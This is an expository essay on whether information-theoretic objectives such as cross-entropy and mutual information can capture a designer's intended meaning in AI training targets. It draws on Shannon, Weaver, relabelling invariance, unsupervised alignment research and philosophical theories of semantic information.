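# Can information-theoretic objectives capture intended meaning in AI training targets?

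## The question and the information theory it needs

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how uncertain an outcome is and how many binary digits, or bits, are needed to record or transmit it. The field began with Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which dealt with telegraphs, telephones and television. Artificial intelligence (AI) engineers later adopted its measures as training objectives. A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text, and each prediction is scored using an information-theoretic quantity. Other methods reward a system for compressing its data or for increasing the statistical dependence between two variables.

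Suppose a designer wants an honest assistant, by which she roughly means one that says what it has good reason to think true and does not mislead people by choosing facts selectively. The training process cannot use this idea directly. It needs a training target, which is whatever the process scores a model against, whether a data set, a set of labels, or a quantity to maximise. So she collects truthful writing, or pays people to mark ten thousand answers as honest or dishonest, and trains the model to optimise a number computed from the result. The target's intended meaning is what she wants it to convey, but the target may fit other things equally well. If her markers cannot check facts, for example, the label "honest" may fit every answer that sounds confident. Can an objective from information theory pick out the meaning she intended, or is it defined in a way that cannot take account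 of meaning?

### Three questions inside "capture"

Asking whether an objective "captures" meaning raises at least three questions. The first is mathematical, and asks whether the objective's value depends on what the data mean or only on their statistics. The second is about learning, and asks whether a system that scores well on the objective develops internal states that represent what the designer had in mind. The third is about conduct, and asks whether the system acts on that meaning once it represents it.

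The answers can differ. A teacher who marks a dictation by counting wrong letters doesn't consider what the passage means. Pupils who understand the passage will still make fewer mistakes, because they can tell which of two like-sounding words belongs there. A swindler knows which of his claims are false and uses that knowledge to lie better. So a proof that an objective ignores meaning does not show that the trained system will ignore it. Likewise, evidence that a system represents honesty does not show that it will be honest.

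### What a designer means by a label

"Meaning" also has two senses that need to be separated. A sentence has a conventional meaning, which any competent speaker of the language can work out, and a person who uses it on a given occasion means something by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* illustrates the difference with "Can you pass the salt?", which is conventionally a question about ability but which the speaker uses to ask for the salt.

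Paul Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, argued that what speakers mean is more basic than what signs mean. He opposed theories that define a sign's meaning as its tendency to cause some attitude in hearers and to be caused by that attitude in speakers. He said such a theory can at best explain a sign's standard meaning, not what a particular person means by it on one occasion. For Grice, a person means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in an audience, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. He compares using a photograph and a drawing to inform a man that his wife is too familiar with someone else. The photograph would convince the husband even if he found it by accident, so showing it to him does not count as meaning something in Grice's sense. The drawing works only if the husband thinks the person who drew it is telling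 him something.

Critics have found cases that Grice's definition does not fit. A pupil who tells an examiner the date of Waterloo does not intend to change what the examiner believes, and the writer of a private diary has no audience. These cases count against the details of Grice's analysis, but they do not affect the distinction between what words conventionally mean and what someone means by them, which is all that the designer's problem requires.

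Intended meaning is what the speaker means, which can differ from the dictionary sense of her words. A designer who labels answers "honest" may mean something stricter than the dictionary does, excluding answers that are misleading overall even though every clause is true. For Grice, only the speaker's primary intention counts towards meaning. If someone gives a man information hoping he will act on it, that action is not part of what the utterance meant. Similarly, a designer's hope that honest assistants will sell well, or leave the public better informed, is not part of what her labels mean.

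His two cases also show why training is an odd way to communicate. A training algorithm computes a score from the labels and adjusts the model accordingly. Identical labels have the same effect whether the designer chose them with care or a faulty script produced them, so they are like the photograph. A model already trained on a great deal of human writing might treat the labels more as a reader would, but that is an empirical question the formulas do not settle.

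### Five quantities

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a source of symbols. Shannon asked for a measure that changes smoothly with the probabilities, that grows with the number of equally likely options, and that gives the same total when someone splits one choice into two successive ones. Up to the choice of unit, only one formula satisfies all three requirements:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

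Here $p(x)$ is the probability of symbol $x$. Entropy can be read as the average number of bits per symbol that the best possible code needs. It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$, when $n$ outcomes are equally likely. Shannon gave little weight to the three requirements and wrote that the real justification of the definition would lie in its consequences. The main consequence is a theorem, stated by Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, that the shortest achievable average code length lies between $H$ and $H + 1$ bits.

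Cross-entropy is what a coder pays when the probabilities come from a model $q$ while the data come from $p$:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 q(x)$$

It is the average number of bits a model needs to encode the data, and it is the loss that next-token training minimises. Part of that cost is unavoidable, since no code beats the entropy of the source. The remainder is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, after the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler:

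$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = H(p,q) - H(p)$$

KL divergence is the average number of extra bits per symbol needed to encode the source with a code based on the model's probabilities instead of the source's own. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

Mutual information concerns two variables. It is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

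$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The last term is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Shannon's example is a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones equally often, and corrupts one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 that counting correct digits would suggest, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. That uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second, and is subtracted from the 1,000. If the noise is so heavy that the output is independent of the input, half the digits still match by chance, but the mutual information is zero because it measures only dependence.

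Kolmogorov complexity drops probability altogether. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, whose work overlapped with that of Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin, wanted a measure for a single object rather than for a source that might have produced many:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,\ell(z) : U(z) = x\,\}$$

$U$ is a universal computer, $z$ is a program for it, and $\ell(z)$ is the program's length in bits, so $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. $K$ is very low for a string of a million zeros and for the first million binary digits of π. For a million coin tosses, it is almost always about a million, because no program that prints the results is much shorter than one that lists them. Changing the programming language changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. No algorithm can compute $K$ for arbitrary strings, so practical methods use computable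 substitutes called description lengths, which count the bits needed to state a hypothesis, or to state the data with the hypothesis's help.

Kolmogorov thought that probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but made little sense for a novel, and he hoped that his definition would do better there. It does assign a novel a number, but it assigns a higher one to a string of random letters of the same length, because the random string lacks the regularities that allow a shorter program to produce the novel. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the two theories agree on average. For any source whose probabilities a computer can calculate, the expected Kolmogorov complexity equals the entropy, give or take the complexity of the source itself.

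### Prediction is compression

A small example from Shannon connects most of these quantities. A source emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac18\cdot 3 + \tfrac18\cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits per symbol.}$$

Someone who knows the probabilities can give the common letter a short code and the rare letters longer ones. A uniform model treats all four letters as equally likely, so a code based on it uses two bits for each.

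| Letter | Probability | Code from the true probabilities | Code from a uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 00 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 01 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 10 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 11 |
| Average bits | | 1.75 | 2 |

The eight letters AAAABBCD take 14 bits in the code matched to their frequencies and 16 in the uniform code. The difference, 0.25 bits per letter, is the divergence of the uniform model from the source. A confidently wrong model does worse than the uniform one. If it gives A and B probability 1/8 each, C 1/4 and D 1/2, its code uses 2.625 bits per letter, which is 0.875 more than the matched code. A model that predicts the next letter better therefore compresses the text better, and the bits saved per letter equal the reduction in cross-entropy.

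The probabilities in this example are convenient powers of one half. For realistic ones, engineers use arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into segments whose widths are the model's probabilities for the next symbol. It keeps the segment for the symbol that actually occurs, divides that segment in turn by the probabilities for the following symbol, and so on to the end of the text. The width of the final segment is the probability the model gave to the whole text, and a binary fraction inside the segment identifies it. A likely text leaves a wide segment, which a short fraction can pick out. A receiver with the same model retraces the steps and recovers the text exactly. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the code length comes to within a bit or two of

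$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Next-token training also uses this score. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that standard language model training maximizes compression. They also used the equivalence between prediction and compression in reverse, turning gzip, an ordinary file compressor, into a text generator by treating continuations that it compresses well as probable. Recent work on compression with language models, such as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), starts from the same equivalence, which makes compressed size depend almost entirely on how well the model predicts.

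Cross-entropy counts the bits needed to encode the data given the model, but not the bits needed to encode the model itself. When Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia with Llama 2, a model of seven billion parameters, the text shrank to 8.9% of its original size. Once they added the parameters to the compressed file, the total was about fourteen times the original size. Total description length and training loss can therefore rank the same models differently, so anyone arguing that compression favours simple hypotheses needs to specify which measure they mean.

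The decomposition of cross-entropy into entropy and divergence matters most to the designer. She cannot lower the entropy of her text, so training can reduce only the divergence. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) likewise describes lossless compression as the problem of designing a distribution as close as possible to that of the data. The ideal model therefore matches the text as people wrote it. If seven in ten passages with a certain opening go on to repeat a popular myth, the predictor with the lowest loss gives the myth a probability of 70% after that opening. The loss contains no term for truth, so honesty has to come from the choice of data or some other source.

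### What Shannon set aside

Shannon left such a term out deliberately. Near the start of his paper, he grants that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to things or are related to them, but says that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." That problem was to reproduce at one point, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another. An information source selects the message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, noise may corrupt the signal in the channel, and a receiver reconstructs the message for its destination. The engineer has to build the system before anyone knows which message will be sent, so it has to work for every message in the set, just as a telephone line has to carry true and false sentences equally well.

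Shannon's remark is therefore narrower than it sounds when quoted alone. It concerns what a communications engineer may leave out, and does not predict what a machine could learn from messages. It does explain the designer's difficulty, because she has borrowed her objective from a problem that required ignoring content, while she wants to single out one kind of content. Entropy and mutual information stay the same if someone renames all the symbols one for one. Philosophers who wanted to measure content had to build separate theories of semantic information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) traces the history of these theories from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap onwards.

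The mathematician Warren Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced Shannon's results to a wider public and sorted the problems of communication into three levels:

- Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately the symbols arrive.
- Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely the symbols convey the desired meaning. Weaver describes it as a comparison between the receiver's interpretation and what the sender intended.
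- Level C, the effectiveness problem, is how well the received meaning leads to the conduct the sender wanted.

Shannon's theory applies first to Level A. Weaver shows how little it has to do with content by imagining a source that chooses between two messages, the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes". If the choice is free, the situation involves one bit of information, and a relay with two positions can signal which message was chosen. Information in this sense depends on what the source could have sent, and it describes the whole situation rather than either message.

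The designer is worried about Levels B and C, which concern whether the assistant has understood "honest" as she meant it and whether it behaves accordingly. Weaver saw that understanding is hard to check. If Mr. Y suspects that Mr. X has not understood him and asks, even a confident yes from Mr. X proves little, because Mr. X may not have understood the question. The designer faces the same problem if she asks her assistant whether it understands what honesty requires. Weaver thought that explanations in terms both sides already share could reduce this difficulty to a tolerable level but never remove it.

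Shannon had called meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem, but Weaver argued that the engineering could still be relevant to meaning. He pointed out that anything lost at Level A is unavailable at Levels B and C, which is hard to dispute. Likewise, a model cannot learn a distinction from a training target that contains no trace of it. But Weaver also claimed that the theory of Level A is, to a significant degree, a theory of Levels B and C. This stronger claim does not follow from the first, and anyone who expects next-token prediction alone to produce an honest assistant relies on something like it.

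## Why relabelling leaves information measures unchanged

A relabelling is a one-to-one renaming of symbols or states. It can change what every symbol stands for, but it doesn't change entropy or mutual information. An objective built only from these quantities therefore gives the same score to two systems that differ only by a relabelling, even when one does what the designer meant and the other does the reverse. This supports the view that information-theoretic objectives cannot capture meaning.

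### The proof

Suppose $f$ gives each symbol $x$ a new name $f(x)$, and no two symbols share a new name. The symbol $f(x)$ turns up exactly as often as $x$ did, so its probability is $p(x)$, and

$$H(f(X)) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x) = H(X).$$

The sum has the same terms as before, attached to different names. Pairs of symbols behave in the same way. If $g$ renames the values of a second variable $Y$, the pair $(f(x), g(y))$ has the probability that $(x, y)$ had, so the entropy of the pair does not change either. Mutual information equals $H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$, and therefore

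$$I(f(X);g(Y)) = I(X;Y).$$

A shorter argument uses a principle that Grünwald and Vitányi discuss, which is that processing a variable cannot increase its mutual information with another. Renaming and undoing the renaming are both forms of processing, so neither can increase mutual information, and renaming must therefore leave it unchanged. The result also holds for continuous quantities, such as the activations inside a neural network, where any smooth invertible map preserves mutual information.

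Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, can change, but only by a limited amount. Take a fixed renaming that a computer can carry out and reverse. One way to print $f(x)$ is to print $x$ and apply the renaming, and one way to print $x$ is to print $f(x)$ and reverse it. So

$$|K(f(x)) - K(x)| \le c_f,$$

where $c_f$ is roughly the length of the renaming code and does not depend on $x$. A random reshuffling of a 50,000-word vocabulary takes about 708,000 bits to write down, or 89 kilobytes, which is negligible beside a gigabyte of text. The bound does require a renaming chosen in advance. Someone who had already seen a million coin tosses could pick a renaming that turns them into a million zeros, but the code for that renaming would have to contain the tosses. Kolmogorov's theory also has its own version of mutual information, and *Algorithmic information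 theory* (2008) shows that its average is close to Shannon's. Replacing probabilities with programs therefore doesn't help the designer.

### A system that obeys and one that does the opposite

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the designer tells a system to turn left or right. One system does as she says 90% of the time. Another does the opposite 90% of the time. Each turns left on half of all occasions, so its action carries one bit of uncertainty. For someone who knows the instruction, the uncertainty that remains is

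$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469 \text{ bits.}$$

Both systems therefore share $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits with the instruction. The proof guarantees that the two values are equal because the defiant system is the obedient one with "left" and "right" swapped.

An objective that rewards mutual information between instructions and actions rewards a system for responding to instructions, whether it obeys or disobeys them. A system that ignores the instruction and obeys half the time by chance scores zero, the minimum. A system that always obeys and one that never does both score the maximum of one bit. Training that raised the score in small steps would make a system that starts out obeying 40% of the time less obedient, because the score falls as obedience approaches 50%.

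### What a fixed data set adds

Cross-entropy can distinguish the two systems. Suppose the designer records demonstrations, each pairing an instruction with the action she wanted, and scores each system on the probability it gives to that action. The obedient system gives it a probability of 0.9, for a cross-entropy of $-\log_2 0.9$, or 0.152 bits, per demonstration. The defiant system gives it 0.1, for a cross-entropy of 3.322 bits.

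| How often the system obeys | Mutual information with the instruction | Cross-entropy on the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.531 bits | 0.152 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.531 bits | 3.322 bits |

The difference comes from the demonstrations, because they record which action goes with which instruction. If the designer had paired actions and instructions the wrong way round, the same formula would have favoured the defiant system. Relabelling leaves cross-entropy unchanged only when the symbols are renamed in both the data and the model, and a fixed data set prevents that.

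The demonstrations are an example of an anchor, a fact from outside the information measure (such as a label, a sign or a causal link) that fixes which symbol stands for what. Choosing between two mappings takes very little anchoring. Each demonstration favours the obedient system by nine to one, so three together favour it by 729 to one.

The relabelling argument shows only that meaning has to come from something other than the formula, so a trained model may still capture it. The argument also applies to next-token prediction. If someone swapped "true" and "false" throughout a training corpus, a model trained from scratch on the altered text could reach the same loss as one trained on the original, and it would write "false" wherever the other wrote "true". The corpus determines how the model uses the words, but grounding, the connection between words and things, is a separate question.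 Methods that search a model's internal states for truth without using labels have a similar problem, because they may find an axis that separates true statements from false ones without determining which end represents truth.

### Why more mutual information need not help

In the late 2010s several groups trained image models without labels by maximising mutual information, and the models did well on standard tests. That success needed explaining, given the invariance proof. *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018) had already reported that maximising information about the whole image was often not enough, and proposed maximising it over local regions.

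Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, investigated why training to maximize mutual information had succeeded. They cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, encoded each half with a neural network, and trained the networks to raise an estimate of the mutual information between the two encodings. They measured how accurately a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, identified the digit from the encoded top half. The same classifier got about 85% right from the raw pixels.

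Some of their encoders were invertible by design. Such an encoder only relabels its input, so the true mutual information stays at its maximum throughout training. The classifier's accuracy still rose during training. The researchers also trained an invertible encoder to make the classifier's task as hard as possible, and accuracy fell below what the classifier achieved on raw pixels, even though mutual information was again at its maximum. Since mutual information was the same for the good encoders and the bad one, it cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

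Researchers cannot compute mutual information exactly for images, so they maximise a lower bound on it, using a function called a critic that scores whether two halves of an image belong together. More flexible critics can give tighter bounds, but Tschannen and colleagues got better representations from simple ones. They also found that convolutional encoders clearly beat plain ones that reached the same bound. They suggested that these methods work by pulling the encodings of matching halves together and pushing the others apart. This changes the distances between encodings, which a relabelling can scramble without affecting mutual information.

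The experiments used small images and a linear classifier, which tests how accessible information is rather than whether it is present. For example, a compressed PNG file keeps all the image's information, but a linear classifier would do poorly on its bits. Both choices limit what the experiments show about larger systems, but they do establish that high mutual information does not guarantee a useful representation. Later work also describes these training methods geometrically. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* that the usual "contrastive" losses place representations on a sphere and push them towards an even spread.

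### Why unlabelled data cannot single out the factors

A disentangled representation has a separate coordinate for each factor behind the data, such as an object's shape, position and colour. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in general, a model cannot learn such a representation from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data.

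For example, if two factors are independent and follow the same bell curve, a plot of one against the other is a round cloud. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes each new coordinate a mixture of both factors, but the cloud looks the same and the new coordinates are still independent. The theorem shows that for any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many one-to-one maps mix every factor into every coordinate without changing the distribution. A generator that starts from the mixed coordinates and unmixes them before drawing produces exactly the same images, so a method that has only the images has no basis for preferring one set of coordinates.

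Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of objective explained on average 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. The objective and the strength of its extra penalty together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Some runs separated the factors well, but no score computed without labels reliably identified them.

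*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later treatment of the theorem by the same group, stresses that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise example for the related task of translating one kind of data into another, such as upright digits into rotated ones. Matching the overall distributions does not guarantee a correct translation. If the source data followed a bell curve centred on $\mu$, the mirror map $x \mapsto 2\mu - x$ would leave the curve unchanged, and a translator could turn a 4 into a rotated 3 without any mismatch in the distributions.

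Shrestha and colleagues prove that one correctly paired example can determine the translation, provided that each source feature affects a limited and distinctive set of target features. Under that assumption, the only possible maps are those that reorder the features or rename the values of each one separately. Matching the distributions reduces these to a finite number. A randomly drawn pair then rules out the wrong maps with probability one, because they agree with the right map almost nowhere. Real data meet these conditions only roughly, but the team reports that ten or fewer pairs usually give sensible results on 128-by-128-pixel images.

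### When structure can undo a relabelling

Researchers can sometimes recover a mapping without paired examples. Suppose the designer's coin is biased and comes up "left" 70% of the time. The obedient system now turns left 66% of the time and the defiant one 34%. Anyone who knows the bias can tell them apart by counting left turns, without seeing which instruction came before which turn. Mutual information is still 0.456 bits for both systems, because it doesn't depend on which action has which frequency. Code-breakers use the same kind of evidence when they guess that the most common symbol in an enciphered English text stands for E.

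Translation without parallel texts is a richer version of this. A program places each language's words in a space where words that occur in similar contexts lie close together, then tries to align the two spaces. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) reports that such methods worked well for pairs like English and Spanish but had 0% accuracy for many distant pairs, including English and Japanese. The paper's improved method reached 14% to 56% for English paired with Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai.

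The methods assume that the two spaces have nearly the same shape, but *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) found that this is not true in general. Similar languages fit the assumption better, but *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019) points out that they also offer easily found anchors, such as words with a shared origin. The methods have thus worked best for similar languages, where they are least needed. Goldwasser, Kalai and Gruber (2022) proved in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* that, for two simplified models of language, errors fall as the language becomes more complex and as the two sides have more common ground.

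Spaces learned by different AI models can match much more closely. A text encoder turns a passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for passages with similar meanings. Two encoders may use entirely different coordinates. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a system called vec2vec that translates between encoders without paired data. They trained it on embeddings of two separate sets of a million passages, with three main requirements:

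- A second network should be unable to distinguish the translated embeddings from genuine ones.
- Translating an embedding there and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between passages.

Among 8,192 candidates, the translated embedding of a new passage was closest to its true counterpart 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders. For one pair, dropping either the there-and-back requirement or the similarity requirement cut accuracy from 91% to zero. Results with CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images, ranged from 0% to 72%.

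Vec2vec's training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) reran vec2vec on ten pairs of text encoders and reported averages instead, since someone without paired data cannot tell which run is best. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, vec2vec averaged 0.41. Their own method, which matches clusters before individual passages, scored 0 to four decimal places, so the encoders did share structure that vec2vec often failed to find.

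Images and text are harder to align. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) treated the task as a search for the matching that best preserves the distances between items. Schnaus and colleagues scaled the idea up to large sets of images and captions and averaged 0.154, against 0.0006 for a CLIP model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Their alignment recovered broad categories, sorting pictures into ten kinds of object with an average accuracy of 47%, compared with 10% for guessing. It often missed fine detail, though a few paired examples helped. They could predict success from how similar the two spaces were, but measuring that similarity requires matched samples. A designer with no matched samples may therefore find the right alignment but be unable to confirm it.

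### Why symmetry defeats these methods

These methods fail when a rearrangement leaves the structure unchanged. *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018) describes the simplest case, in which two points are equally probable and a mapping can swap them with no detectable change in the unpaired samples. A fair coin has this symmetry, so counting left turns works only when the coin is biased.

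Distances help only if they break the symmetry. Let $D^1_{ij}$ and $D^2_{ij}$ be the distances between items $i$ and $j$ in two systems. An alignment method looks for the matching $\pi$ that minimises

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i,j}\left(D^1_{ij} - D^2_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2.$$

If a rearrangement $\sigma$ leaves every distance in the first system unchanged, then $L(\pi\circ\sigma) = L(\pi)$, so the true matching ties with a false one. Xu and Kanan (2026) demonstrated this in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* with nine evenly spaced hues on a colour wheel, where turning the wheel by one step preserves every distance. Giving the search 64 times as many attempts reduced the average misplacement only from 0.638 to 0.623. With nine irregularly placed points, the search found the right answer every time. Adding more evenly spaced hues would not have helped, but changing which nine colours were shown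 to image models reduced badly wrong alignments from 75% to 2%.

Syrota and colleagues prove a general version for two models of the same data that agree on distances. Unpaired samples determine the alignment if and only if the only rearrangement that preserves both the distances and the distribution of the data is the one that leaves everything in place. They also show that nearly all distributions meet this condition, because a small bump in the right place breaks a symmetry. This is compatible with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which concerns only distributions and so allows maps that distort distances.

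Near-symmetries still cause alignment errors in practice. Flipping every face photograph from left to right hardly changes the distribution of faces. In Syrota and colleagues' failed runs on face images, the alignment matched 87% to 99% of faces to their own mirror images. Contrastive training may make such failures more likely because it tends to spread representations evenly over a sphere, and an evenly covered sphere looks the same after any rotation.

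### Newman and Putnam

Philosophers met the same problem when they asked how much a person knows about the world by knowing its structure. Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that people can infer how things in the external world are related, even if they cannot know what those things are like in themselves. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* (Champagne, 2012) recounts the reply of the mathematician Max Newman, who called the claim true but trivial. If we pair each person in a family tree of five with any five stones, we can call one stone the "parent" of another whenever the corresponding people are parent and child. The stones then have the structure of the family. Any collection with enough members can be given any structure like this, so knowing the world's structure appears to amount to knowing only how many things it contains.

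One reply is to count only relations picked out in advance, because a claim about those can be false. This rules out the stones' "parenthood", which someone invented to make the structures match. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that a rival reply, which adds phrases such as "it is physically necessary that", ends up needing this restriction too. The restriction also explains why aligning embeddings is a real discovery. Each encoder's distances were fixed before anyone tried to match them, and the match could have failed, as it did for English and Japanese words. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, reads the objection as the more modest claim that knowing a structure is far from trivial but leaves open which objects occupy which places. An anchor supplies that information.

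Hilary Putnam applied a similar argument to language. Suppose "Paris" referred to Rome, "Rome" referred to Paris, and "is in France" applied to a thing whenever its counterpart under the swap is in France. "Paris is in France" would still be true, because "Paris" would refer to Rome, whose counterpart, Paris, is in France. "Rome is in France" would still be false. By adjusting every predicate in this way, Putnam could reassign words across all the objects in the world without changing the truth value of any sentence. Even a complete list of true sentences would therefore not determine what its words refer to.

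David Lewis replied to this argument in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He held that some properties are more natural than others, and that this difference in the world limits which interpretations are admissible. For example, being in France is a far better candidate for the meaning of a phrase than being the swap-counterpart of something in France. The University of Manchester's *Letter of the Month September 2018* (2018) notes that Lewis credited this reply to Gary Merrill, who had suggested it to Putnam's opponents without endorsing it. Putnam's defenders can answer that the word "natural" can itself be reinterpreted. Lewis's defenders respond that naturalness is a fact about the world and constrains reference whether or not anyone states it. Even if they are right about human language, an AI designer's labels may fit both a natural property and a contrived one. A model will then learn the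 natural one only if its data, design or earlier training makes it favour natural properties.

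## What philosophers add to Shannon's theory to get content

Relabelling leaves entropy and mutual information unchanged, so a theory of content needs to add something that relabelling would change. Philosophers have proposed several additions: a language that describes possible states of the world, truth, laws of nature, biological function, the inferences that receivers draw, and survival. Most of their theories keep probabilities and add one of these. The philosophers disagree partly because they set out to explain different things, from how much a sentence asserts to what a frog's visual system represents.

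### Ruling out possible states

*An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) starts with a small formal language that has names for individuals, a few simple predicates, and words such as "and", "or" and "not". A state description specifies whether each predicate applies to each individual, and so describes one way this small world could be. The content of a sentence is, in effect, the set of states it rules out. In the paper's example, a census records whether each of three inhabitants is male or female, and young or old. That makes six yes-or-no questions and 64 possible states. "The first is male and young and the second is female and young" rules out 60 of them and leaves four open, because it does not mention the third inhabitant.

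To measure content, they give every state a probability before any evidence comes in. If $p(s)$ is the total probability of the states in which sentence $s$ is true, the two measures are

$$\text{cont}(s) = 1 - p(s), \qquad \text{inf}(s) = \log_2\frac{1}{1-\text{cont}(s)} = -\log_2 p(s).$$

Two atomic sentences, A and B, make four possible states. If all four are equally probable, the measures come out like this:

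| Sentence | States left open | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.75 | 2 bits |
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| A or B | 3 | 0.25 | 0.415 bits |
| A or not A | 4 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A and not A | 0 | 1 | infinite |

There are two measures, inf and cont, because they add up under different conditions. Inf adds up when two sentences are independent. If A and B are independent and carry one bit each, together they carry two. Their cont values don't add up, because the state in which both are false would be counted twice. Cont adds up when two sentences rule out no state in common, as with A and "if A then B", whose cont values of 0.5 and 0.25 sum to the pair's 0.75. Inf doesn't add up for that pair, because 1 and 0.415 bits sum to less than the 2 bits the sentences carry together.

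The formula for inf looks exactly like Shannon's, but it uses the probability that a sentence is true, whereas Shannon's uses the probability that a source sends a message. A broken weather station that transmits "rain" every day has zero entropy, but its sentence still rules out every dry state because it belongs to an interpreted language.

However, a sentence's interpretation is reflected in the set of states it excludes, not in its inf value. Carnap and Bar-Hillel require the probabilities to stay the same if someone swaps two individuals or two predicates, or replaces a predicate with its negation. "This answer is honest" and "this answer is dishonest" therefore carry one bit each. An objective that rewarded high inf would favour sentences that rule out a great deal, whether or not they were true, and would give a contradiction the highest score.

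They accepted that last result, writing that a contradiction "asserts too much; it is too informative to be true." They also accepted that "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, since it is true in every state, but allowed that a person might still learn something from it. Their measure describes an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics. English is a further problem because it can describe infinitely many possible states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory avoids this problem only by keeping to a finite language.

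They also set aside what the sender of a sentence intended to convey. They left that question, Weaver's Level B, to a later theory that would include speakers and hearers. They hoped their own theory would help with it the way the theory of ideal gases helps with real gases.

### Requiring truth

Luciano Floridi thought the score for contradictions showed that something had gone wrong. In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, he argued that information has to be true. On his view, "false information" is not information, just as a "false policeman" is not a policeman, whereas a "false leg" is still a kind of leg.

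His measure starts from the actual situation and asks how far a statement departs from it. The discrepancy, $\vartheta$, runs from −1 to 1, and informativeness is

$$\iota = 1 - \vartheta^2.$$

Floridi's model world, like the census, has three individuals, two properties and 64 states. For a false description, the discrepancy $\vartheta$ is minus the share of its details that are wrong. For a true but vague statement, it is the share of the 64 states in which the statement would hold. A complete and correct description scores 1. A description with one of its six details wrong scores 0.972, whereas a true statement that holds in 63 of the 64 states scores 0.031. Tautologies have a discrepancy of 1 and contradictions −1, so both score zero.

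The measure reflects how close a statement is to the truth, which cont and inf do not. When there are nine people in a library, "there are ten people in the library" is false but close, while "there is someone in the library" is true but says little. Floridi grants that the false statement may be more useful in practice, although he does not count it as information.

Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, found that the formula for false statements does not give contradictions a zero. "The first inhabitant is male and the first inhabitant is not male" has one true half, so its discrepancy is −1/2 and its score is 0.75. A description that gets all six details wrong scores zero, even though it could have been true. Floridi can still stipulate a zero for contradictions, as Medeiros (2026) reads him in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, but then the zero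 does not come from the measurement. The zero for the wholly wrong description is also odd because anyone who knows that every detail is wrong can reverse them all and recover the truth, just as the designer could use the system that always does the opposite of what she says. Coghill's replacement measure treats messages that contradict each other as equally informative.

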